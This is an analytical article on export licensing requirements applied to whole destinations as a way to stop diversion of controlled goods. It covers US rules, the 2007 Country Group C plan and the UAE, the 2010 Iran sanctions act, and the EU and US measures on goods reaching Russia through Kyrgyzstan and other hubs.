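# Export Licences for Whole Destinations as a Means of Preventing Diversion

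## How export licences work and how goods are diverted

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most trade does not need one. States that control exports typically keep a list of goods with military or other sensitive uses, appoint an authority to decide on applications to ship them, and leave enforcement to customs officers, the police and the courts. According to *The national implementation of export controls*, a chapter of a European online course on non-proliferation, the authority tends to base its decision on who will use the item in the destination country and for what purpose.

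Diversion occurs when an exported item goes to a user, use or country that the exporting state has not authorised. Goods are often diverted through a third country to which they may lawfully be exported. One remedy is a destination-wide licence requirement, under which every shipment of the covered goods to that third country needs a licence, whoever the buyer is.

### The four triggers

In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their starting point is permission. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out what exporters may not do, a person may ship without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Four facts about a sale can create that requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for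 Using the EAR* puts them to the exporter as plain questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it and what will they do with it? (A fifth question concerns conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

The exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry gives one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. If the chart has an X for the destination under any of the item's reasons, the shipment needs a licence unless it qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship on set conditions. So for most listed goods, whether a licence is needed depends on both the item and the destination. An item that fits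 no entry is classified as EAR99, and its exporter does not need to check the chart.

An unlisted item can still need a licence because of its destination alone, but only if the United States has placed special controls on that country. Under an embargo, nearly everything needs a licence. The controls on Russia and Belarus are narrower. Supplements to the EAR describe particular goods, most of them EAR99, that need a licence for those two countries.

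The remaining triggers, the user and the use, apply to unlisted items anywhere in the world. An exporter may not deal with a person in ways that a denial order against that person forbids, and needs a licence to supply certain named companies or to supply items for certain uses, such as weapons programmes. BIS can also tell an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence. British officials have a similar power over unlisted goods, which the government describes in its guidance on *Military end-use controls*.

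The general prohibition on supplying forbidden users and uses applies to someone who does so "knowingly". The prohibitions on shipping listed goods to charted countries, and on shipping to embargoed ones, do not contain that word. So when an unlisted item is going to a country that is not under embargo, the government's control over the sale depends largely on what the exporter knows about the buyer, or on what officials have found out and told the exporter.

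### Transit, transshipment and re-export

Goods are in transit when they cross a third country without leaving the ship, plane, train or lorry that carries them. If workers unload and reload them there, the movement is a transshipment. A transshipment hub is a country through which large volumes of goods pass on their way elsewhere, whether or not anyone resells them there. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another.

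Licensing officials care less about whether goods are unloaded on the way than about whether their final destination was fixed when the journey began. American law treats an export that will pass through other countries as an export to the final one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security treats re-exports the same way. Britain drew a similar line for goods passing through its territory. The Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on Transit and Transhipment Controls* (2010) let many listed goods pass through without a British licence on three conditions. First, they had to stay on board or travel on a single through bill of lading or air waybill, and in either case leave within 30 days. Second, the exporter had to have settled their destination before they left the country of origin, and it could not have changed since. Third, they had to have left that country lawfully. Controlled goods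 that cleared British customs needed an export licence to go to any other country.

Resale in a hub breaks this chain because the new owner has no contract with the maker. American jurisdiction continues after the sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items of American origin remain subject to the EAR "wherever located", as do some foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or come from American technology. But not everything subject to the EAR needs a licence. An unlisted component can pass through five owners in three countries while remaining subject to the EAR, without any of the owners having to ask permission.

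The EAR also restrict routes. An exporter may send goods through any of 17 named countries, including Georgia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, only if a licence or exception covers the transit or the goods could be exported to that country without a licence. Under this rule, an unlisted item that needs no licence for Kazakhstan can therefore pass through Kazakhstan.

### One shipment, and who knows what

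In a hypothetical case, a company in Ohio makes a motor controller that is on no control list, and a distributor in a hub country orders 500 of them. The maker knows the item, the price and the distributor's address. It checks the distributor's name against the published lists and finds no match. When asked about their use, the distributor says the units are for resale to factories in the region. The maker needs no licence. It keeps its records and clears the goods through customs, so the American government has a record of what left and for which country.

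On the way the box changes ships at a port. The carrier knows what is on the shipping papers and nothing more.

The distributor clears the goods through the hub's customs and sells them to a trading company across town. This sale crosses no border, so no customs officer sees it. The distributor knows who its customer is, but may not know that the trading company is three months old and has only one client. The maker does not know about the sale.

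The trading company knows its client, a drone factory in a country under American embargo. The diversion happens when it ships the 500 controllers there, described as machine parts, without the American licence that the re-export requires. The hub's customs officers see a shipment of machine parts, which the hub's own law may not restrict. American officials, who would have refused the sale, learn of it only if someone later recovers a controller and traces its serial number.

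The trading company has broken American law but may have nothing in the United States that could be seized. The maker has not broken the law unless it knew about the diversion or missed signs that it should have seen. If the distributor had been buying for the factory all along, the first voyage would have been part of an export to the embargoed country, but the maker's paperwork would have looked the same.

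### Two kinds of destination-wide requirement

A government can impose a destination-wide licence requirement on nearly all goods, including unlisted ones, or on one class of goods that previously moved freely to that country. Under a broad requirement, exporters would need licences for the motor controllers, but also for office chairs and tractor tyres. A requirement limited to one class, such as the American chip licence rule of 2026 for five countries, does not affect the rest of the country's trade.

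The United States has several broad licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups Cuba, Iran and Syria under "comprehensive controls". Those on Cuba cover virtually all exports, and BIS's *Cuba export controls* sets out a general policy of denial, with exceptions for medicines, civil aviation safety and telecommunications, among other things. Iran is subject to both BIS licensing and a full embargo run by the Treasury Department. North Korea has its own section of the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *North Korea export controls*, every item subject to the regulations needs a licence except unlisted food and medicine. BIS introduced this requirement in January 2007 by extending an existing one on listed goods, after North Korea's missile launches and nuclear test of 2006. BIS's *Temporarily occupied Crimea region of Ukraine and covered regions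 of Ukraine* sets out a requirement in almost identical wording for Russian-occupied areas of Ukraine.

The licence requirement for exports to Syria is much broader on paper than in practice. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Syria*, still requires a licence for everything except unlisted food and medicine. Since 2 September 2025, however, a licence exception has covered exports of unlisted items unless the user or use is itself a problem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Syria export controls*. In practice, the requirement is now for listed goods.

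Licence requirements for Russia also began with a limited range of goods. The first new requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) covered listed items in Categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List. Unlisted goods, which are described in supplements, are controlled separately.

All these requirements apply to the place that the United States wants to keep goods from, and none of the broad ones applies to a country because goods pass through it. Belarus comes under many of the same controls as Russia, but it seems to be a target in its own right, since officials deciding on exports to the occupied areas of Ukraine weigh any benefit to the Belarusian government or defence sector alongside any benefit to Russia's.

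For sales to hubs, the embargoes depend on what the seller knows. The Treasury's rule on Iran prohibits a sale to someone in a third country if the seller knows or has reason to know that the goods are "intended specifically" for Iran (*Prohibited exportation, reexportation, sale, or supply of goods, technology, or services*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations). A companion rule, which CustomsMobile also reproduces, applies a similar test to foreign firms that re-export certain American goods. The word "specifically" leaves considerable room for diversion. A distributor who buys for general stock and later sells a tenth of it to Iran may have given the American maker no reason to know that any of it would go there.

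### What a licence for the hub is meant to add

Now suppose the motor controllers need a licence for export to the hub country. The delivery address alone triggers the requirement, so the maker has to apply before shipping.

The first benefit of requiring a licence is that officials can review a sale before the goods leave the country. They can ask who the distributor's customers are and compare the answers with intelligence that no exporter has. They can also require the parties to be named. A British individual transhipment licence, for instance, covers a set quantity of specific goods and specifies the consignor, consignee and end user. Such a licence is poorly suited to a distributor who wants stock for unknown future customers, which helps a government worried about diversion but burdens an honest wholesaler.

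The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on the licence review policy, the stated starting point for decisions. With limited exceptions, BIS applies a policy of denial to the occupied areas of Ukraine. It reviews most North Korean applications case by case, and it presumes approval for listed goods going to Syria for commercial uses that support the country's development. A licence requirement for a hub could come with any of these policies. A presumption of denial would make it close to an embargo on the hub, while under a presumption of approval officials would need a reason to refuse a licence.

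The requirement also changes what the American government must prove to hold the maker liable. Without it, a prosecutor or regulator who wants to hold the maker responsible for what happened in the hub has to show what the maker knew. Once a licence is required, shipping the controllers to the hub without one is itself a breach, and the government needs to establish only what the item was, where it went and that no licence or exception covered it. But if the maker obtains a licence and the distributor then lies, the government again has to show what the maker knew, and the trading company across town is no easier to act against than before.

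A licence can also carry conditions, and breaking a condition is a separate violation of the EAR. Governments may ask the recipient to sign for delivery, certify the end user in advance, or accept an inspection after the goods arrive. Officials can then check compliance in the hub, if they have staff there and the local authorities let them in.

Exporters already have to document every export, with or without a licence, but a licence requirement also gives the government a named end user and a declared use before the goods leave. If a controller is later found in a drone, investigators can start from that declaration. A government can get some of this information with less effort by requiring only advance notice. For example, exporters of American farm goods to Cuba may use a licence exception if they first notify BIS, which then has up to 11 business days to review the transaction. However,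 one notice can cover a series of shipments, so the record is less detailed.

The remaining mechanism is pressure on the hub's government. Licensing delays the hub's honest importers, who complain, and a government that wants the requirement lifted has a reason to police its own traders. The EAR contain a roughly similar bargain, in which countries that have committed to "substantially similar" controls on Russia and Belarus are exempt from an American licence requirement on certain foreign-made goods connected with Crimea. That exemption rewards governments that have already agreed to cooperate, whereas a licence requirement on a hub would penalise one that has not, and could as easily cause resentment as better customs work.

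### A screening example

How much diversion licence review can prevent depends on how well officials can tell diverters from honest buyers. Suppose exporters apply to make 1,000 shipments to a hub, and the buyers would divert 20 of them. If officials refuse 60% of those 20 and mistakenly refuse 5% of the other 980, they stop 12 diversions and block 49 honest sales. Buyers still divert 8 of the 939 approved shipments.

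The share of diverted goods among approved shipments falls from 2% to about 0.9%. Officials are twelve times as likely to refuse a diverter as an honest buyer, but roughly four out of five refusals still go to honest buyers. This is because honest applications outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so refusing a small share of them produces more refusals than refusing a large share of the diverters' applications.

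If officials cannot tell the two apart, they refuse both at the same rate, and it matters little which rate they choose.

| Officials' policy | Diversions stopped | Honest sales lost | Shipments approved | Diversions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 60% of diverters, 5% of honest buyers | 12 | 49 | 939 | 8 (0.9%) |
| Cannot tell; refuse 61 at random | about 1 | about 60 | 939 | about 19 (2%) |
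| Cannot tell; refuse 60% of everyone | 12 | 588 | 400 | 8 (2%) |

In both of the lower rows, the approved shipments are exactly as risky as the original 1,000, so officials can reduce the number of diversions only by cutting trade in the same proportion. The odds of diversion among approved shipments are the original odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of diverters whom officials let through divided by the share of honest buyers whom they let through (here 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42). If officials are guessing, the two shares are equal and the odds do not change.

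The share of shipments that buyers will divert matters as much as the officials' skill, and it bears on the choice between the two kinds of requirement. If officials still refused 60% of diversions and 5% of honest sales, but buyers would divert only 2 shipments in 1,000, officials would block about 42 honest sales for each diversion they stopped. The share might be that low if the requirement covered office chairs. If it covered goods that smugglers particularly want, and buyers would divert 200 shipments in 1,000, officials would stop 120 diversions and block 40 honest sales.

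This calculation holds the number of attempted diversions at its level before the licence requirement. In practice, some diverters would give up without applying, in which case the figure of 12 understates the benefit. Others would order through a neighbouring country for which no licence is needed, and some of the 12 shipments counted as stopped would then still reach the drone factory, a few weeks late.

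## The American plan to list countries of diversion concern, 2007 to 2010

In February 2007 BIS proposed tightening licensing for certain countries because goods passed through them on the way to other countries. It named no countries, but the obvious candidate was the United Arab Emirates. American companies sold nearly $12 billion of goods there in 2007. Dubai, its trading centre, is about 70 miles across the Gulf from Iran, and as many as 400,000 Iranians lived in the Emirates, many of them traders who bought goods in Dubai and re-exported them.

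### What American officials found in Dubai

The Commerce Department had sent an inspector, Mary O'Brien, to the Emirates in 2002. The New York Times reporter Eric Lipton described her work in *U.S. Alarmed as Some Exports Veer Off Course* (2008). She visited companies that had ordered American goods subject to export controls. One supposed woodworking shop had ordered a metalworking machine that could also shape missile components. She found almost no sawdust there, and the few employees could not explain why they wanted the machine. In nearly 40% of her inspections over four years, controlled goods were missing or the recipient would not cooperate.

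That rate overstates the problem if O'Brien mostly chose companies that already looked suspicious. But even if only half of the bad inspections were diversions, about 20% of the companies she visited would have diverted goods. At that level, screening as accurate as in the earlier example would stop more diversions than honest sales.

The case that most damaged relations began in 2005, when American investigators found a chip in an unexploded roadside bomb in Iraq. They used its serial number and shipping records to trace it from the manufacturer, AMD, to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, and from there to Iran. The Commerce Department had not required a licence for the sale because it did not consider the chip particularly powerful. It also had no authority over Mayrow, a foreign company, and the Emirates did not immediately close the company down.

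In a speech in December 2006, Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, complained of an "alarming lack" of oversight in the Emirates. According to ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE*, he warned that the United States would act if the Emirates did not adopt and implement export controls within months. He did not say what action the United States would take.

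### Country Group C

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, which help determine which licence exceptions and other rules apply to them. Group C was empty. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007), published on 26 February, Padilla announced that BIS was considering filling it with "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The document was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which American agencies use to ask for views before they propose the text of a rule. BIS gave the public two weeks to reply.

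BIS proposed to choose countries by criteria that included:

- the volume of transit and transshipment;
- inadequate controls on exports and re-exports;
- a demonstrated inability to control diversion;
- a government not directly involved in diversion;
- a government unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept shipments.

The fourth criterion looks odd as a reason for suspicion. Presumably BIS intended the group for countries whose governments failed to police private traders, and meant to deal in other ways with governments that diverted goods themselves. The first criterion would count against any busy port, however well run. BIS gave no thresholds and did not explain how it would weigh the criteria against each other.

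It was equally vague about licences. Policy for a listed country "would likely change", perhaps through narrower licence exceptions, new licence requirements or new end-use controls. Exporters might have to make more applications and face stricter review, more conditions and longer delays while officials checked buyers. BIS did not specify which goods it would cover. That mattered for cases like Mayrow's, because AMD did not have to apply for a licence for the sale, so stricter review would not have affected it.

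The export lawyer Clif Burns (2007) thought the wording was coy, because a list that left licensing unchanged would be pointless. He called the notice "a shot across the bow aimed at the UAE".

### The public comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* (2007) contains nine replies, including one from the Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Two American manufacturers, Hittite Microwave and Extreme Networks, wrote only to ask which countries the bureau was considering. Without a provisional list, they could not tell whether the plan would affect them.

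The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter export controls, supported the plan and wanted the Emirates among the first countries listed. It argued that a listing might push the Emirates towards controls of their own. It also asked BIS to consider how much a country traded with states such as Iran, which would help to distinguish ports with a diversion problem from those that were only busy.

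The organisation attached a chronology of more than two decades of diversion. In 2003, for example, Emirati customs officials let 66 American high-speed switches, of a kind that can detonate nuclear weapons, go on to a businessman in Pakistan despite US protests. The same year, the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan sent centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai towards Libya.

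An export manager at another American company, Pacific Sky Supply, wanted Malaysia on the list because of its "unwillingness to cooperate" in intercepting shipments. She thought Singapore was questionable too, but was not sure.

The Telecommunications Industry Association, with 600 member companies, strongly opposed the plan. Export control classifications applied to about 80% of the industry's business, from mobile phones to network equipment. The association warned that while American exporters waited for licences, they would lose sales to foreign competitors, whose products might be less secure. Some members also ran factories and distribution centres in countries that BIS might list, so delays there would disrupt deliveries across a whole region.

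This argument is stronger for some goods than others. If a buyer can get a similar phone from another supplier, an American licence requirement may do little more than shift the sale to that supplier. The requirement matters more for a component that only American companies make. The association also put the cost of compliance programmes at more than $637,000 a year for a large company, but that estimate covered existing programmes. Nobody could calculate what Group C would add without knowing which countries and goods it would cover.

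### How the Emirates escaped a listing

On 12 March 2007, the day the comment period closed, the Emirati economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said she was "very confident" that her country would not be put in Group C. According to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007), she was confident because the Emirates had drafted a new export control law with the Commerce Department.

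The Emirati cabinet approved the draft that month. Padilla then told American officials that the Emirates would not be in the group, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Burns. Lipton reported that Emirati diplomats and lobbyists had meanwhile appealed to the State Department and the White House. Burns suggested, without offering evidence, that a plan by the oil services company Halliburton to move its offices to Dubai might also have contributed.

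The Commerce Department dropped its threat against the Emirates about a month after publishing the notice, and around five months before the Emirates had an export control law. Federal Law No. 13 was enacted in August 2007 and took effect on 1 September. It banned unlicensed exports of military equipment, ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to ExportLawBlog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws*, the government could also ban other exports on grounds ranging from national security to the environment.

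Aaron Dunne, a former British customs official, examined the law in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2012) and judged its offences reasonably comprehensive and comparable in scope to the European Union's. However, the law referred to an annexed table of strategic goods that the Emirates had still not formally published when Dunne wrote in March 2012, so exporters could not tell which goods needed a licence. The implementing regulations were also still in draft.

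American officials knew by October 2007 that the Emirates still had much to do on export controls. In a leaked diplomatic cable from that month, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, they praised the Emirates for passing the region's first comprehensive export control law, but reported that many of the Emirati officials' questions were fairly basic, including how to structure a licensing system.

### Title III of the 2010 Act

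Three years after the notice, the U.S. Congress wrote a version of the plan into law as Title III of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which the President signed on 1 July 2010. The conference report on the Act (U.S. Congress, 2010) cited several studies showing that Iran was still obtaining sensitive equipment, some of it American, and suggested that smugglers might be sending it through other countries.

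The process begins with a report by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The Director had 180 days, until 28 December 2010, to identify each country whose government he believed was allowing diversion to Iran, and must update the report at least once a year. Under Congress's broad definition, a government allows diversion if it knows, or has reason to know, that smugglers are using its territory. A government that received an American tip about a trader could therefore fall within the definition even if it lacked the means to stop him.

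The range of goods is much narrower. American goods count only if they are on the Commerce Control List or its military counterpart, the United States Munitions List, and are capable of making a material contribution to Iran's weapons of mass destruction, ballistic missiles, advanced conventional weapons or support for terrorism. Title III also covers anything that a United Nations Security Council resolution bars from export to Iran. The unlisted motor controller in the earlier example would come under the Act only if such a resolution covered it. The same would be true of the chip that passed through Mayrow and ended up in a bomb, if it was on neither American list.

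The President must then designate a country as a Destination of Diversion Concern if he determines that its government allows "substantial" diversion. This duty is weaker than it looks, because it arises only after the President himself has made that determination. The criteria closely resemble those of 2007, but Congress replaced the total volume of transshipment with the volume of goods actually diverted to Iran, so a busy port alone no longer counts against a country.

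After designating a country, the President must send Congress a list of the goods he has determined are passing through it to Iran. Within 45 days of that report, he must require a licence to export any of them to the country, with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement covers the whole destination but only the listed goods, and each designated country would have its own list. BIS's plan had covered re-exports as well as exports, but the text refers only to exports. As written, it would not require a dealer in Germany, for example, to get a new licence to resell American goods to the designated country.

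A government can delay the requirement by cooperating. The President may postpone it for 12 months if he determines that the government is doing all of the following:

- setting up or strengthening an export control system;
- intercepting goods on their way to Iran;
- complying with and enforcing the Security Council's resolutions on Iran.

The President must also decide that American help with the country's controls is appropriate, and report to Congress on the steps that country's government is taking. The help might include training officials, exchanging data and encouraging the country to join the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states cooperate to intercept weapons shipments. The President can renew the delay each year indefinitely if he makes the same findings and updates the report.

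The designation ends when the President certifies that the country has strengthened its controls enough to prevent the diversion. He may also waive the licence requirement if he determines that doing so is in the national interest. Title III as a whole lapses only if he certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and stopped pursuing weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles.

Under these terms, the Emirates would have gained less from a draft law than they did in 2007. A designated country that had a new bill and had made some seizures could at best get a year's delay, after which the President would have to report on its progress again.

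### Whether any country was ever listed

The United States does not appear to have publicly listed a country under either scheme. BIS did not follow its 2007 notice with a rule placing countries in Group C. Title III is still in the U.S. Code, and the President delegated his functions under it in September 2010, according to the U.S. Code's *Destinations of Diversion Concern* (2019). However, no licence requirement is known to have followed.

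A secret designation is harder to rule out. The Director's reports may be classified, and so may the President's reports on designating a country and delaying its licence requirement. A President could have designated a country in secret and postponed the requirement year after year. But he could hardly have kept the requirement secret once it took effect, because exporters would have had to comply with it.

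BIS later regulated exports to the Emirates through other parts of the EAR, including the chip licence rule of 2023. In July 2026 it moved the Emirates from two groups of countries that raise weapons concerns to the favoured group A:5, as Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) explained.

### Why the two laws came when they did

The evidence that American pressure affected the Emirati law is fairly strong. The economy minister publicly linked the law to Group C, and the cabinet approved the draft within weeks of the notice. Dunne reported that the notice was "widely considered" the tipping point. The Emirates also made 14 amendments to the law within about a year. Dunne took this as a sign that they might have rushed the law to relieve the pressure.

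But the Emirates had begun work on a law long before the notice. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliged every state to control exports that could help to spread weapons of mass destruction. That December the Emirates told the United Nations that they expected to complete a draft law "in the very near future". By February 2006 they had also set up a task force to work with the United States on the problem. A year later they created a committee to oversee export controls. The American embassy reported its creation 11 days before BIS published its notice.

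Some of this activity may have been a response to American pressure, since Padilla had issued his warning in December 2006. The Emirates would probably still have passed a law eventually, but the threatened listing seems to explain why they finished it in 2007, when by their own account the draft had been close to completion for more than two years.

The evidence that American pressure had an effect is weaker for Malaysia. In the spring of 2010, its parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act, the country's first comprehensive export control law and the basis for its 2025 chip permit. This was three years after the Group C notice and shortly before Title III became law. The bill that became the American act of 2010 was already before Congress, so fear of a listing could have played a part, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

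Malaysia also had its own reasons. Resolution 1540 applied to it as much as to the Emirates, and the Khan affair had exposed a Malaysian factory as a source of centrifuge parts. The country's police chief said the company had not known the parts were bound for Libya. A licensing system would have let officials ask about the parts' final destination before they left the country.

### Whether the threat did better than a listing

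With this threat, BIS obtained an export control law from its main target without writing a rule or making American exporters apply for any extra licences. Negotiators in the U.S. Congress saw a similar effect in an earlier law on foreign investment in Iran's oil industry. No administration had imposed the law's sanctions, but the negotiators thought the "mere threat" of them had arguably reduced the supply of capital. They also complained that the failure to enforce sanctions might have encouraged Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

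But it is much less clear that the Emirati law stopped diversion, which was the aim. By April 2008 the Emirates had closed more than 12 companies that they suspected of illegal exports or money laundering, and had arrested a businessman over a metal used in nuclear reactors. American officials told Lipton that some recent cases encouraged them, although the details were classified.

Others saw little change. The deputy president of the Iranian Business Council in Dubai said the law had "virtually" no effect, and the head of an Iranian trading company said he was still shipping products with American-made parts as usual. Michael Turner, who ran the Commerce Department's enforcement office until 2007, was still waiting for evidence that the Emirates were enforcing the law. These are individual accounts from the law's first seven months, so they are not evidence of how well it worked later.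 Updated inspection results to compare with O'Brien's 40% would have been more useful, but the Commerce Department declined to release any to The New York Times or congressional investigators.

Progress remained slow. According to an American cable of July 2009, published by WikiLeaks (2009), Emirati officials explained the amended law and the office that was to coordinate its implementation. The UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing* called the law "stringent", but the government could not enforce it fully without a published control list. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, which runs to 2017, credits the Emirates with reforms since 2007 but warns that their free trade zones leave them vulnerable to diversion.

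A listing could have controlled shipments directly, whether or not the Emirates enforced a law of their own. American officials could have refused sales to companies like the woodworking shop, and kept the licence requirement in place until the Emirates had published a control list and begun issuing licences. But diverters could have ordered through another port, and honest importers would have faced delays. The Emirates might also have withdrawn cooperation that Washington valued, such as hosting Navy ships and inspecting containers bound for America for nuclear threats. Because BIS never tried a listing, its effects cannot be compared with what the threat of one achieved.

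The threat's main weakness was that the Commerce Department gave it up early. Once Padilla had promised to leave the Emirates out of Group C, they had less reason to hurry with the control list and the regulations. Dunne dates significant progress from 2008 and attributes it mainly to the Emirates' plans for nuclear power. To carry out those plans, they had to assure other countries that sensitive reactor equipment would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme.

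## Ordinary goods reaching Russia through third countries

Fifteen years after BIS threatened to list the Emirates, Western governments faced the same problem with Russia. They banned the sale of many goods to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russian arms makers began to order those goods through companies in other countries. Few of the goods were advanced. They included chips, bearings and aerials for missiles and drones, and machine tools for making them. Exporters could send most of these goods to Kyrgyzstan or Turkey without a licence.

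The European Union, the United States and Britain agreed on a list of the goods that mattered most, rather than requiring a licence for everything bound for such countries. They used different methods to keep the listed goods from Russia. The EU barred two kinds of goods from going to one hub, the United States mainly named suspect companies, and Britain gave its officials the power to stop individual shipments.

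### Fifty customs codes

In May 2023 the US Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a joint alert about nine categories of goods that Russia was buying for the war. McKinney (2023) used the alert's categories to study trade in battlefield electronics in *U.S. FinCEN & BIS High Priority Items List*. Britain published its own version of the list on 30 May (UK government, *Russia sanctions common high priority items list*, 2023). By July the American list had 38 items. BIS then added seven more, including bearings for heavy vehicles and aerials for navigation systems. Five further codes for machine tools brought the total to 50.

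The Common High Priority List, as its authors call it, has four tiers:

- Tier 1 has four codes for integrated circuits, which precision-guided weapons need and Russia does not make at home.
- Tier 2 has five codes for other electronics.
- Tier 3 covers electronic components that more suppliers can provide, along with bearings and other mechanical parts.
- Tier 4 covers equipment for making and testing circuit boards, and computer-controlled machine tools.

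The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) links these goods to Russian weapons, including the Kalibr cruise missile, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter.

Each item on the list is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. Shearron's *Russia Common High Priority List* contrasts these codes with the technical classifications on which American export controls usually depend. A technical entry can separate a chip above a certain performance from one just below it, which is useful when a government wants to withhold only the most capable goods. But a cruise missile can use chips that fall below every threshold. American law puts most such parts in EAR99, a broad category that also includes goods such as office chairs, so the technical list had no specific entry for the goods that officials now wanted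 exporters to watch.

Customs codes solved that problem. Traders also have to declare them at almost any border, including in hubs whose officials have never used the American control list. The European Commission expected customs services in partner countries to use the list of codes against diversion through their territory. Governments also compile trade statistics by customs code, so they could see which countries had suddenly begun to import more of a listed item.

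The disadvantage is that the codes are broad. Code 8517 62, for example, covers machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or data. This includes both office routers and equipment that receives data from a drone in flight. An official who sees only the code cannot tell which is being shipped, and a dishonest trader can also write a false code on the form.

In the United States, all items on the list need a licence for export or re-export to Russia and Belarus, or for transfer within them, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023). Listed items do not necessarily need a licence for every other destination. For exports to a hub, the list works mainly as a warning. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States explained the list to companies and universities in joint guidance, which BIS published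 as *Exporting Commercial Goods*.

### The EU's power to bar goods from a hub

The EU's design comes closest of the three to a destination-wide licence requirement. In June 2023 the Council of the European Union added Article 12f to Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade with Russia. The text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12f*, bans the sale of named goods, "whether or not originating in the Union", directly or indirectly to anyone in a named third country. It also bans related services, such as brokering, finance and technical help.

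This is formally a ban rather than a licence requirement, but it has exceptions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1214* (2023), which created the article, lets national authorities authorise a sale to the hub on the same conditions as a sale to Russia. A factory in the hub that does not divert goods must therefore qualify on grounds that the EU wrote for Russia, such as the cyber security of European-owned companies. For most buyers the result is close to a licence requirement with a presumption of denial.

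The Council made the power hard to use. It can name only goods that the EU already bars from Russia and that run a high and continuous risk of diversion there. It can name only a country that has "systematically and persistently failed" to prevent this, despite European outreach and help. The regulation's recitals, which are its explanatory opening paragraphs, set out a sequence:

1. The EU talks to the hub's government and offers technical assistance.
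2. If diversion continues, it acts against the companies involved, for instance by putting them on a sanctions list, and then reopens talks with the government.
3. If these steps are plainly inadequate, the Commission prepares a technical analysis, including trade data to show that other measures have failed.
4. The EU presents its preliminary findings and intended action to the hub's government and asks for its views.
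5. The Council votes, and every member state must agree.

The Council should then review the listing at regular intervals, taking into account any measures that the hub's government proposes. The American act of 2010 gives a government a renewable 12-month delay in return for cooperation, but Article 12f does not. The hub's government has its opportunity to cooperate before the listing, and any one of the 27 member governments can extend that period by opposing the listing, which requires unanimity.

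### Kyrgyzstan, April 2026

The EU first used the power almost three years after gaining it, in a measure the Council adopted on 23 April 2026 as part of the 20th package of sanctions against Russia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) bans exports to Kyrgyzstan of metalworking machining centres (customs code 8457 10) and data transmission machines (8517 62). The Council explained that arms makers use machining centres to produce precise metal parts, and that armies use the transmission equipment for field communications and drones.

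The EU's case against Kyrgyzstan rested on trade data and failed talks. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of high-priority items from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of these items to Russia were 1,200% higher. The EU's sanctions envoy had repeatedly raised the problem with Kyrgyz officials, but the Council found that Kyrgyzstan had neither adopted nor enforced sufficient measures against re-export to Russia.

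Kyrgyz officials deny that they knowingly helped Russia. According to *Санкции ЕС против Кыргызстана. Борьба за суверенитет и экономический баланс*, an article on the Kyrgyz news site vb.kg, they attribute the growth in imports partly to new infrastructure, power projects and factory modernisation. This could explain some of the machining centres, but not why exports of high-priority items to Russia also rose.

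The Council supported the ban with percentages for the whole high-priority list of 50 codes, but it barred only two of those codes and left out chips, which make up the top tier. In the recitals, the Council explains what the two barred goods are for, but not why it barred only those two. European companies may still send chips to Kyrgyzstan if they have no reason to think the chips are going on to Russia.

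A weaker safeguard covers those sales. Since 20 March 2024, a rule that Better Regulation also reproduces has required EU exporters of high-priority items to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside a group of partner countries. A distributor who intends to deceive the exporter will still sign, but the clause gives the exporter a reason to end the relationship if the goods turn up in Russia.

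### Why the United States named companies instead

BIS could have required a licence for every high-priority item going to a country such as Turkey. Instead it added suspect companies to its list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence, and wrote to individual American suppliers. In these letters, BIS might warn that a customer had shipped goods to Russia, or go further and require a licence for sales to that customer. Even a warning has some legal effect, because a supplier who has received one can hardly claim ignorance later.

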